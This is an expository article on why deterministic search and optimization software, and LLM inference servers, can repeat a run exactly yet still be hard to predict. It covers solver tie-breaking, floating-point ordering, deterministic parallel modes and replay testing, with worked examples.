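# Reproducibility versus Predictability in Deterministic Search and Optimization Systems

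## What deterministic search software does, and three properties it may have

Search and optimization software looks through a large set of possible answers for one that meets stated conditions, or for the best one that does. Grid operators use it to choose which power stations run, airlines use it to roster crews, and engineers use it to check that a program can never reach a forbidden state. Much of this software is deterministic, or becomes so with the right settings, meaning that the same program, given the same input on the same machine, goes through the same steps and returns the same output. This repeatability does not guarantee that anyone can say beforehand how a run will go, though an overseer (the assessor, auditor, regulator or operator who must judge whether a system is safe to use) can easily take it to mean that the system will behave as expected.

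A solver's running time can vary widely even when the problem stays the same. *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of the open-source solver SCIP on neos-2624317-amur, a problem from the public benchmark library MIPLIB 2017, with a limit of four hours per run. The runs differed only in the seed, the number that starts the solver's pseudorandom generator, and in the order of the problem's variables and constraints. Neither change alters the problem itself. Most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 had not finished after four hours. The number of cases the solver examined ranged from 2,837 to 3,794,640.

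Each of these runs used a single thread and a fixed seed, so repeating one on the same machine should produce the same steps in the same order. Adegbindin and colleagues did not test this, and because their time limit is measured in clock time, a run that hit it might stop at a slightly different point the next time. Even if a run repeats exactly, the overseer cannot tell from it how the next seed will turn out. A hundred runs do give a proportion, 11 in 100, but only for this one problem, which is an extreme case. Many of the other problems in the study varied little.

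### How the software finds an answer

SCIP solves mixed-integer programs (MIPs), which are optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) gives the general form as minimizing cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where certain entries of x must be whole numbers. The vector x holds the decisions and c their costs, and each row of A, with its entry in b, defines one constraint. Whole-number variables can represent choices such as whether a power station is on or off. They also make the problem NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every case. Dropping the whole-number requirement gives an ordinary linear program, called the LP relaxation, which standard methods solve efficiently.

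An exact solver is a program that, given enough time, finds an optimal or correct answer and proves it. For MIPs the basic method is branch and bound. Suppose a utility needs at least 12 megawatts. Large units supply 5 megawatts each at a cost of 8, and small units supply 3 megawatts each at a cost of 6. The relaxation, which allows fractions of a unit, runs 2.4 large units at a cost of 19.2, so no real plan can cost less than that. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with at least three large units and one with at most two. The cheapest plan in the first case uses exactly three and costs 24. In the second case the relaxation costs 20, so a plan cheaper than 24 may exist, and further splitting finds one with two large units and one small one, for 22. The only remaining case has at most one large unit, and its relaxation also costs 22. No plan there can be cheaper than the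 one already found, so the solver discards the case without exploring it, which completes the proof that 22 is optimal.

Each case is a node of the search tree. A solver that opened the "at most two" side first would have found the 22 plan before the 24 plan and reached the same optimum. The order hardly matters in a tree this small, but in a large one an early choice determines which good plans the solver finds soon, and therefore how many later cases it can discard. Modern solvers must also choose which cutting planes to add. These are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation without removing any whole-number answer.

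SAT solvers determine whether the variables of a logical formula can be given true and false values that make the whole formula true. A solver usually gives a variable a value and works out what follows. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver records the combination of values responsible so that it won't try it again, then backs up. SMT solvers extend this to formulas that also include numbers, arrays and other kinds of data, using specialised procedures for each. In program verification, the formula describes an input that would make the program break a requirement. If no values satisfy the formula, the program, as modelled, meets the requirement on every input.

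Planning programs search over sequences of actions. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), describes planning as computation that composes a workflow from a set of actions to reach a goal. A warehouse robot's route is a simple example of such a workflow.

When a problem is too large or too irregular for exact methods, people use metaheuristics, which are general search methods that look for good answers without proving them optimal. Simulated annealing starts from one answer and tries random changes to it. It keeps every improvement and some changes for the worse, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. Accepting worse answers helps the search move past an answer that no small change would improve. A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by evolving a population of candidate answers over many generations.

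Deterministic software can make choices that look random by using a pseudorandom generator. This is a formula that turns a seed into a long series of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same series. Simulated annealing with a fixed seed is therefore deterministic. Exact solvers have seeds too. Lodi and Tramontani explain that the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX use a generator in some internal operations, to break ties between equally good candidates and to speed up the computation.

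### Reproducibility, stability and predictability

Bitwise reproducibility means that the same program, input, settings and machine give exactly the same output, bit for bit. The definition includes the machine because the same program can behave differently on another one. According to Lodi and Tramontani, Danna reported in 2008 that the same version of CPLEX performed very differently on two kinds of computer when solving the sports-scheduling problem 10teams. On a Linux system, it needed 2,731 steps of its linear-programming routine and no branching. On a system running AIX, IBM's version of Unix, it needed 122,948 steps and 1,426 nodes. Adegbindin and colleagues give the times as 0.41 seconds on Linux and 41.39 seconds on AIX.

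Stability means that a small or meaningless change to the input changes the software's behaviour only slightly, if at all. A meaningless change, such as reordering the constraints or renaming the variables, produces an equivalent input. A small change alters the problem slightly, as when forecast demand rises from 12 megawatts to 12.01.

Predictability means that an overseer can say something correct and useful about how the system will behave on a new input before it runs. This excludes trivial statements, such as "the program will either finish or not", and looking up the result of an earlier run.

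A system can have any one of the three properties without the other two. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint, is reproducible but has neither of the other properties. Changing one letter of the file flips about half of the fingerprint's bits, and the only known way to find a new file's fingerprint is to compute it.

Tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, have a predictable total but are not reproducible. Two series of 10,000 tosses will in practice never match, but the number of heads will fall between 4,850 and 5,150 in about 997 series out of 1,000. The total is also fairly stable. Predictability can be separated from stability by having an input number select the coin, with even numbers selecting the fair coin and odd numbers selecting a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Raising the input by one then changes the total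 by about 4,000 heads, but an overseer who knows the rule can still forecast it to within about 150.

An example of stability on its own is more contrived. A sealed program turns an outdoor temperature into an electricity price. The price moves smoothly with the temperature, but its last few digits differ from run to run because several processor cores add up the numbers in whatever order they finish. An overseer who has seen neither the formula nor any past output has no basis for predicting the price at 20 degrees. After a single run at 20 degrees, the overseer can predict that the price at 20.1 degrees will be close to that result. Stability therefore supports forecasts for inputs near those already run, provided the overseer knows how near they must be.

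In ordinary speech, people confuse reproducibility, stability and predictability. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described knowing what will happen in terms of stability: "if I change the input slightly, you change the output slightly." In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 people what it means to feel able to predict an AI system, and one described reproducibility: "given a certain input it should always produce the same output." Both properties are reasonable to want, but neither is the same as being able to forecast what the system will do.

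### The definition in ISO/IEC 22989

In the standard's own definition, predictability is the property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for the standard, reproduces this definition. An AI system here is an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A solver that schedules power stations fits that description well enough.

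Like the definition above, this one bases predictability on what people can reliably assume, and it does not mention repeating a run. The standard uses separate terms for related ideas. Reliability, meaning consistent intended behaviour and results, is closest to reproducibility but does not require bit-for-bit identical results. Robustness, the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, is closest to stability, but a solver could maintain its average speed while individual runs vary widely.

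ISO/IEC 22989's definition differs in two ways that matter to an overseer. It does not require the assumption to concern a new input, so a thoroughly tested list of old cases could satisfy its wording. It also covers only the output, so read strictly, it would let a system count as predictable even if nobody could say whether its answer will take a minute or a day. This restriction seems to come from the definition's history. The committee adapted it from a 2019 technical report, where the assumptions concerned personal information "and its processing by a system", and left out processing when it rewrote the phrase for AI. NIST's *Predictability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has nearly the same privacy wording as the 2019 report and also covers processing.

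### Four things an overseer may want to anticipate

A system can be predictable in one respect and opaque in another, so a forecast of its "behaviour" is too broad to judge. Even the hash function's running time is easy to forecast. For search software, it helps to separate the path of the search, the running time, the answer, and whether the answer meets a stated requirement. The table compares an exact solver with a metaheuristic that stops after a set number of steps.

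| What the overseer wants to anticipate | Exact solver, left to finish | Metaheuristic, set number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path of the search | Can differ completely between seeds | Differs between seeds almost by design |
| Running time | Can range from seconds to hours on one problem | Roughly the number of steps times the cost of a step |
| Answer | The problem fixes the optimal value; the choice among tied answers may vary | Varies with the seed, in value as well as in detail |
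| Meeting a requirement | The constraints hold if the solver is correct; a deadline may not | Depends on the requirement, and often needs a check |

Most people who oversee these systems care least about the path the search takes. Few grid operators, for example, care which of two cases a solver examined first. Developers do care, because a fault may appear only on certain paths and because the path largely determines the running time.

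Running time becomes a safety matter when a decision has a deadline, because an optimal schedule for the next hour is useless if it takes two hours to compute. On neos-2624317-amur, an overseer who needed a proven optimum within four hours would not have had one in 11 of 100 runs.

The overseer has to define what counts as the same answer. Two runs of an exact solver that both finish should agree on the lowest cost, within small numerical tolerances, but they may return different plans. If two identical power stations could each supply the last few megawatts, one run may switch on the northern station and the other the southern one. Both plans cost the same, but people who live near the stations might well care which station is used.

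It is often easier to predict whether an answer will meet a stated requirement than to predict the full answer. The utility's overseer can say before any run that whatever plan a correct solver returns will supply at least 12 megawatts, because the solver returns only plans that satisfy the constraints. This holds even for untried seeds and demand figures, and the overseer doesn't need to know the search path. However, the solver's correctness must be established separately. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) focuses on this kind of forecast: how well people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety, which it defines over problem instances, systems, users and outputs together. Under that approach, a solver with an erratic search path may still be predictable on the indicators that matter.

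### The claim that determinism makes behaviour known

An assurance argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. It may include determinism as a reason for confidence. Its inclusion often reflects a stronger claim that an overseer knows in advance how a deterministic system will behave.

The claim has some support. If the exact input is available beforehand, the overseer can run the system on it and count on getting the same result again. Removing randomness also removes an obstacle to forecasting. In an experiment with 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of texts, Schuff and colleagues found that adding randomness made people's predictions of the program less accurate. The program did not feel less predictable to them, however, which is a reason to distrust an overseer's sense of familiarity with a system.

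The same paper borrows a distinction from the theory of uncertainty that shows where the claim is weakest. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not having observed enough of it. Fixing the seed and the machine removes the aleatory kind but not the epistemic kind, which is the overseer's whole difficulty with an input the system has not yet processed. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) similarly notes that data-driven systems can be unpredictable even when they are "frozen" and no longer learn or adapt while in operation. Determinism guarantees that a new input has exactly one outcome, but for the claim to hold, the overseer must also be able to learn something about that outcome without running the system.

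## Testing whether a run can be repeated exactly

Anyone who cites determinism in an assurance argument needs a system that repeats its runs exactly. An overseer can check this by running the same job again and comparing the runs. Gurobi promises that its solver will return the same solution and follow the same search path when given the same model and parameters on the same computer, even when several threads share the search. The promise has exceptions, and software outside the solver can also make runs differ.

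### Seeds, ordering and addition

The simplest cause of a difference between runs is an unseeded random generator. Many programs take a seed from the clock or the operating system when the user supplies none, so each run draws different numbers, though Gurobi's own seed has a fixed default. Seeding every generator solves this. A Python script may use one generator from the standard library and another from a numerical package, and seeding one does not seed the other.

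The effect of hash tables is harder to notice. A hash table stores each item at a position computed from the item's content, so a program that loops over the table may read the items in an arbitrary order. Python changes its hash function for text every time it starts. A script that loops over a set of power-station names to build a model can therefore list the variables in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the solver's input. Sorting the names first prevents this. Gurobi also advises users to compare model fingerprints, which are short codes that the solver computes from each model and prints in its log.

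Even in plain addition, the order of the additions can change the result. Computers usually store fractions in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, and they round each result to the nearest number they can store. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The first calculation rounds 0.1 + 0.2 up to 0.30000000000000004, and the excess remains after the next addition. The second has no such excess because 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.5.

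The gap here is only about 10⁻¹⁶, but it can be much larger when a sum mixes large and small numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ evaluates to 0 and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) evaluates to 0.1. The article also reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Solvers routinely add long lists of numbers, and a difference in the last digit can create or break a tie between two candidates and so redirect the search.

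Several things can change the order of addition. Threads that add to a shared total as they finish may do so in a different order on every run. A compiler may regroup a sum to make it faster. A numerical library may use different routines on different processors, so one machine keeps four partial sums and another keeps eight. Some processors also multiply and add in a single step, rounding once where others round twice. Apart from thread timing, these causes usually stay the same on one machine, so repeating the run there won't reveal them. A container image, which packages a program with its libraries, fixes the compiler's choices and the library versions but not the processor.

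### Moving to another machine

A solver's performance can depend heavily on the machine. When Danna ran 10teams on two computer architectures using the same CPLEX 11 source code, the solver needed 45 times as many iterations of its linear-programming routine on AIX as on Linux. Lodi and Tramontani attribute the gap to differences in floating-point arithmetic and compiler optimizations. The processor, operating system and compiler all changed together, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

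In *Crazy MIP search tree exploration*, a discussion on Gurobi's support forum, a teacher and a student ran the same model file on the same Windows build of Gurobi 9.0.3, with four threads each. Both logs show the same model fingerprint, the same 981 iterations for the first relaxation and the same figures for several more lines. After that, the teacher's run explored 20,779 nodes in 96 seconds, while the student's explored 1,047 in less than 3 seconds. Both proved the same optimum, 238. The teacher repeated the run several times, reset the PC and reinstalled Gurobi, but saw no improvement.

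Gurobi's staff replied that the solver is deterministic only for the same model on the same computer with the same parameters. They gave Ryosuke a similar answer in *How can Gurobi be deterministic considering "Performance Variability"?*, adding that the solution process may vary even between machines with similar specifications. An operator that keeps a backup server therefore has to test both machines. Their default settings can also differ. On a second student's computer, which had eight processors, Gurobi used eight threads by default.

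### Deterministic threads and clocks

When threads share a search, each can use the others' results. If they pass on results immediately, a thread that the operating system briefly pauses may share a good plan later than it did in the previous run, and the other threads meanwhile explore cases they would otherwise have discarded. A deterministic parallel mode makes the threads exchange results in a fixed order, regardless of their speed.

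This can slow a run, because fast threads must sometimes wait for slow ones. CPLEX uses its deterministic mode by default, but IBM's *parallel mode switch*, a page of the CPLEX manual, also describes an "opportunistic" mode that synchronizes less and may run faster. FICO's Xpress solver offers the same choice. Users can sometimes see the waiting when CPLEX runs several algorithms on one linear program and takes the winner's result. According to AIMMS's *Parallel Concurrent Optimizer*, the log may show a solution and then nothing more for a considerable time while CPLEX deterministically selects which algorithm's result to accept.

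CP-SAT, the constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools, can return different solutions to the same model on the same PC. Thomas (2022) reported this in *Randomness in CP-SAT search*, and the OR-Tools developer Laurent Perron replied that the default parallel search is not deterministic. With one worker, Thomas got the same results every time. An interleaved mode, which hands out work in batches of fixed size, should also be deterministic, even with several workers, but it can be much slower.

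None of these modes guarantees a repeatable run under a time limit in seconds, because how much searching the solver does in a second depends on what else the machine is doing. In *Same model, same parameters, but different solutions*, a Gurobi user ran a large model three times on a cluster with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Gurobi's staff concluded from the logs that the search followed the same path each time. The first run reached one point on that path after 501 seconds, but the others took 1,718 and 1,741 seconds, probably because other jobs were competing for the processors. When time ran out, the first run had a solution with a value of 53,456, and the slower runs had one with a value of 53,779 (lower is better).

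Memory limits can have a similar effect. On a still larger model, one of the same user's runs apparently finished its first relaxation just before reaching a 30-gigabyte limit, and went on to find four solutions. Two other runs hit the limit and returned nothing. Determinism also required competing algorithms to wait for one another, which took about 19 of the first 413 seconds of the successful run, according to its log.

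Deterministic clocks avoid the problem with seconds by counting computational work. In the three runs that followed the same path, the first relaxation took 41, 94 and 70 seconds, but 19.57 of Gurobi's work units every time. According to the Gurobi manual page *WorkLimit*, a limit in these units stops a given model at exactly the same point on the same hardware. CPLEX counts "ticks", and a sample run in IBM's *deterministic time limit* averaged about 710 ticks per second.

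| Solver | Parallel search by default | Deterministic clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPLEX | Deterministic | Ticks, whose length in seconds varies with the platform and its load |
| Gurobi | Deterministic, with some exceptions | Work units, each very roughly a second on one thread |
| Xpress | Deterministic | Work units, which FICO describes as independent of the machine |
| CP-SAT | Not deterministic | "Deterministic time", in units meant to be close to a second |

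One of Gurobi's exceptions can occur under default settings. With the default value of the Method parameter, the solver sometimes runs a nondeterministic race between algorithms, and Gurobi recommends the values 0, 1, 2 or 4 to prevent this. Callbacks, functions that users write for the solver to call during the search, can also make runs differ in a deterministic mode. IBM warns that different threads may call them in a different order each time.

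A work limit makes the answer repeatable but doesn't fix the finishing time, which matters to an operator with a deadline. The operator can set a work limit that the run will normally reach first and keep a limit in seconds as a backup. The log should then record which limit ended the run, because a run stopped by the time limit may not repeat. In *Seeding CP-SAT solver* (2023), a user switched on the interleaved mode and still got varying solutions, possibly because the settings included a time limit in seconds.

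### The same effort for language models

Language models also depend on long sums, and their developers have been working on making runs repeat exactly. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same text.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

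The answers varied because of changes in batch size, not because threads raced one another. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor (GPU), split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always gives the same set of answers, but each user controls only one request and sees answers that change with the traffic. Anyone running a replay test on a shared service therefore has to establish what the full input is and whether they can reproduce all of it.

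Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

Two open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer deterministic modes that follow this approach. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) introduced SGLang's mode, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34%. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its mode as a beta version. The slowdown can be far greater on large models. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on four GPUs and found that the deterministic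 modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. With the standard settings, however, changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Much of the work in 2026 aims to reduce that overhead. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, which adds 4 to 17% to the time per token. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's size and shape so that ordinary kernels are sufficient. *LLM-42* (2026) runs the fast kernels, then checks the result against a reference calculation and redoes any part that differs.

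A program's deterministic mode can fail to reproduce results exactly, so an overseer shouldn't take its name as evidence that it works. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two configurations of each program's deterministic mode. They varied the batch and other details of processing, and compared the models' raw scores bit for bit. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test, and one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when only the batch changed. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3.

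### A replay test

The following procedure suits a solver, and most of it carries over to other software.

1. Save the model in a file that the solver can read directly. Fix the program, its libraries, every parameter, the seed and the number of threads, and use a work limit in place of a limit in seconds.
2. Record all of these, along with the processor type, the operating system, the model fingerprint and the reason the run stopped.
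3. Run the job once, and compute a hash of the answer and another of the search log. Repeat the job and compare both hashes with the originals.
4. Repeat it again on a busy machine, after a restart, and on every machine that will run the system in service.
5. Rebuild the model from the original data several times and check that its fingerprint stays the same.

Solver logs already contain much of the information needed for step 2. Gurobi 12 prints the processor model and its instruction set, and d-krupke's sample CP-SAT log begins with the version, parameters, number of workers and model fingerprint.

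The log needs its own hash because two runs can reach the same answer by different routes, as the teacher and the student did. *Assessing performance on different systems* (Janes, 2010) reports a similar case, in which the open-source solver Couenne gave the same results on three Linux machines but with different numbers of nodes, cuts and iterations.

Raw logs rarely match, however, because they contain clock times. FICO's *DETERMINISTICLOG* documents an Xpress setting that replaces clock times with work units and leaves out memory use. With other solvers, the tester has to remove such details, and deleting the time column may not be enough. Gurobi prints some progress lines every few seconds, so a slower run prints them at different stages of the search. In the three cluster runs, even the work count of an algorithm that lost the race varied slightly, from 51.74 to 51.90 units, although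 the search followed the same path. When hashes differ, the tester should find the first line that differs and work out whether the search changed or only the reporting did. The most important entries to compare are the nodes, iterations and sequence of solutions found.

The number of repeats needed depends on how rare a difference the overseer wants to catch. If each run has a probability p of differing from the usual result, independently of the others, then the probability that n repeats all give the usual result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Catching a difference that occurs in one run in ten with 95% confidence takes 29 repeats, and catching one that occurs in one run in a hundred takes 299.

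Making runs longer is often a more efficient way to find differences than adding more runs. In the Feynman test, someone who compared only the first 103 tokens of ten answers would have seen no difference about 92% of the time. Comparing just two complete answers would have revealed a difference at least 92% of the time, because the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000. The number of differences also depends on the input. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested vLLM's first batch-invariance patch on consumer graphics cards, sending 1,000 identical requests at a time. One model gave 6 distinct outputs for one prompt and 632 for another.

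About 30 repeats of a few long, difficult jobs, spread over quiet and busy periods, are a sensible start for a multithreaded solver. A single-threaded program with no clock or memory limit needs only a handful, because little in it can vary. Hundreds of repeats on one idle machine are less useful than they might seem, because they all test nearly the same timing. Hardware can matter as much as timing. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM determinism test that failed intermittently on one type of GPU and passed on others.

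If every hash matches, the system repeated these jobs exactly on these machines under the loads tried, and any remaining differences are probably too rare for this number of repeats to detect. Developers can then reproduce a fault, and investigators can replay a recorded decision, as long as the conditions stay the same. A software update or a new processor requires a new test.

Qin and colleagues state that passing their comparisons does not establish determinism beyond the cases tested. For their own serving system, Vosti, they supply a machine-checked proof that covers batching and scheduling in general, though it still relies on a trusted compiler. A system that repeats the same wrong result every time would satisfy their definition of determinism, and it would also pass a replay test. A replay test also holds the input fixed, so even a perfect score does not show what the solver will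 do when someone reorders two constraints or changes a demand figure in the third decimal place.

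## How a small change redirects a search

A solver can take a different path when someone reorders its input, even if it has no bugs. During a run, it makes thousands of choices between options that are equal under its rules, and it has to break each tie using something other than the meaning of the problem, such as the order of the input.

### Equal scores and the order of the list

When a MIP solver splits a problem into cases, it scores each candidate variable and branches on the highest-scoring one. It chooses cutting planes in much the same way. Candidates often tie, and the most common rule then picks the first in the list. The list follows the order in which the solver loaded the variables, which depends on the input file. Two files that describe the same problem but list its variables in different orders can therefore lead the solver to branch on different variables.

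According to Lodi and Tramontani, Koch and colleagues traced performance variability to this "imperfect tie-breaking" in the 2011 paper that introduced the benchmark library MIPLIB 2010. No practical score fully separates the candidates. A perfect branching score would reflect how much work each choice leads to, but a solver would have to do that work to compute the score. Strong branching tries out only one level of splitting for each fractional variable, and even that takes so much computation that solvers can use it only in a reduced form.

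SAT solvers also have to break ties between variables. They usually read a formula from a DIMACS file, which numbers the variables. Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, note that solvers such as CaDiCaL and Kissat break ties by choosing the variable with the lowest number. In the branching rule they analyse, every variable starts with a score of zero, so the numbering alone determines the solver's first choices.

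Lodi and Tramontani describe an experiment by Fischetti and Monaci in which adding a redundant constraint changed CPLEX's running time. Fischetti and Monaci chose 38 problems on which CPLEX had been slow. To each one they added a constraint requiring the sum of the variables to be at least −1, which excluded nothing because none of the variables could be negative. They made nine versions of each problem, with the variables in a different random order inside the new constraint, and this changed the order in which CPLEX loaded them. Average running times were between 0.75 and 1.09 times the original, and eight of the nine versions were faster. The constraint gave the solver no useful information, but the problems had been selected because they ran slowly in their original order, so almost any other order was likely to do better.

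In *Improving branch-and-cut performance by random sampling* (2015), Fischetti, Lodi and colleagues describe such choices as arbitrary but deterministic. A fixed rule produces the same choice every time for the same file, but may produce a different one for an equivalent file. A solver could avoid this by first putting every input into a standard order. Samar and colleagues give a fast procedure that does this for one family of formulas, but it returns an arbitrary order for any other formula.

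### A contradiction among irrelevant variables

A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a formula contains these four clauses:

- x1 or x2
- x1 or not x2
- not x1 or x2
- not x1 or not x2

Each of the four clauses rules out a different combination of values for x1 and x2, so no assignment satisfies them all. The formula also has 20 other variables that no clause restricts.

When plain backtracking reaches a conflict, it tries a variable's other value without recording what caused the conflict. If it branches on x1 first and sets x1 to true, the third clause forces x2 to be true and the fourth forces x2 to be false. Setting x1 to false leads to the same kind of conflict between the first two clauses. Having tried both values, the solver reports after 2 conflicts that the formula has no solution.

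If the solver branches on the 20 irrelevant variables first, it goes through all 2²⁰ combinations of their values and meets the same two conflicts under each, for a total of 2²¹ (2,097,152) conflicts. With 60 irrelevant variables, this order would produce more than two quintillion conflicts, while the better order would still produce only two.

Both runs could come from one deterministic program that always branches on the lowest-numbered variable, and each run would repeat exactly. One file numbers the contradictory variables 1 and 2, and the other numbers them 21 and 22.

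Clause learning, in which the solver records the cause of each conflict, removes this particular gap. The solver also jumps back past decisions that played no part in the conflict (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022, *Too much information*). If the solver has set all 20 irrelevant variables and then makes x1 false, the conflict depends only on x1, so the solver learns that x1 must be true and undoes the 20 irrelevant decisions at once. Making x1 true causes a second conflict, and the solver stops because no decisions remain to undo. It needs 2 conflicts whether it sets x1 before or after the irrelevant variables.

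Other gaps remain because the order of branching also affects which clauses the solver learns. Samar and colleagues studied the Ordering Principle, a family of formulas describing a finite ordered set in which every item has a smaller one, which is impossible. They proved that one deterministic clause-learning solver refutes these formulas in polynomially many steps, whereas plain backtracking needs exponentially many, whatever order it branches in. But they also cite earlier proofs that clause-learning solvers with similar fixed branching rules miss short proofs on some other formulas. Even on the Ordering Principle, in an experiment they cite, the solver Glucose scaled well with one setting of its branching rule, 0.6, and badly with another, 0.95.

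*On CDCL-based proof systems with the ordered decision strategy* (Mull, Pang and Razborov, 2019) examines solvers that always branch on the earliest unset variable in a fixed order. With one learning scheme, such a solver is only as powerful as ordered resolution, a restricted proof method that needs exponentially long proofs for some formulas that other methods can prove in short ones. A different learning scheme removes the restriction in theory, but Mull and colleagues know of no solver that uses it, and their result assumes that the solver makes ideal choices elsewhere.

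### Several optimal bases for one bound

MIP solvers also make arbitrary choices when they solve the LP relaxation. The simplex method, a standard way to solve it, moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow until it can prove that no point has a better objective value. It describes a corner by a basis, a set of variables whose values follow from the constraints once every other variable is set to one of its limits, often zero. Here, a relaxation is degenerate when several bases are optimal. Fischetti and colleagues note that degeneracy is common and that current simplex programs return an arbitrary optimal basis.

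Suppose the utility that needs 12 megawatts can run its large units at either a northern or a southern site. The relaxation can then use 2.4 units in the north or 2.4 in the south, with the same bound of 19.2. The solver branches on the number of units at whichever site has the fractional value. The two possible search trees are mirror images here because the sites are interchangeable. In a real problem, constraints such as power line capacity would distinguish the sites, and one tree could be much larger than the other.

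Simplex programs detect such alternatives through reduced costs. The reduced cost of a variable outside the basis is the rate at which the total cost changes as the variable increases and the basic variables adjust to keep the constraints satisfied. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), in *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering*, give the formula for a problem with constraints Ax = b:

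c̄ⱼ = cⱼ − c_Bᵀ B⁻¹ Aⱼ

Here cⱼ is the variable's own cost and Aⱼ is its column of coefficients in the constraints. The matrix B holds the columns of the basic variables, and c_B holds their costs. Each of the utility's large units supplies 5 megawatts at a cost of 8, so with the northern units in the basis, B is 5 and c_B is 8. The southern units have a reduced cost of 8 − 8 × (1/5) × 5 = 0, so using them instead would not change the total cost. A small unit supplies 3 megawatts at a cost of 6, so its reduced cost is 6 − 8 × (1/5) × 3 = 1.2, and using one would raise the total cost.

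A short proof shows why a reduced cost of zero leaves the objective unchanged. Suppose xⱼ rises by an amount θ. To keep Ax = b true, the basic variables must change by −θB⁻¹Aⱼ. Adding the cost of both changes gives

change in cost = θcⱼ − θc_Bᵀ B⁻¹ Aⱼ = θc̄ⱼ

If c̄ⱼ is zero, the cost does not change for any θ that the constraints allow. If c̄ⱼ is within a small ε of zero, the cost changes by at most θε. The same argument works with the sign reversed when a variable moves down from its upper limit.

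A slight change in the data can also move the solution from one basis to another. If the cost of a southern unit falls from 8 to 7.999, only the southern solution is optimal. The bound falls only from 19.2 to 19.1976, but a solver that previously put 2.4 units in the north now puts all 2.4 in the south.

To test whether the choice of basis affects the search, Adegbindin and colleagues built a small problem with 12 yes-or-no variables and one continuous variable. Many solutions of its relaxation reach the same bound with different fractional variables. Over 1,000 seeds, standard SCIP needed between 6 and 20 nodes, and deliberately choosing the basis narrowed the range to 6–8. They designed the problem to produce this effect, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

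Solvers can't just return the best basis, because nobody has a workable definition of "best". Fischetti and colleagues note that a basis that leads to good cutting planes may be a poor start for the heuristics that round fractional solutions to whole numbers. Switching to an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the inside of the allowed region, doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a basis. Lodi and Tramontani explain that such a method reaches the unique centre of the set of optimal solutions but then moves to an arbitrary corner of that set.

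### How differences compound

A run follows its old path to the end only if every choice stays the same. If a run makes n choices and a change to the input alters each one independently with probability p, the whole path stays the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this is about 50% for 693 choices and about 5% for 3,000.

The choices in a real search are not independent, and some are more likely to change than others. Ties may cluster at the start of a run, and a single reordering can change the outcome of many ties at once. The formula also gives only the chance that the two paths stay identical, not how far apart they move after they split.

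How far a small change redirects the search depends partly on when it happens, and Lodi and Tramontani warn that early divergence is the worst. In a balanced binary tree, a change at the first node can affect the entire search below it, while a node ten levels down has only about a thousandth of the tree below it. The effects can also reach other parts of the tree, since a good solution found early lets the solver discard branches everywhere.

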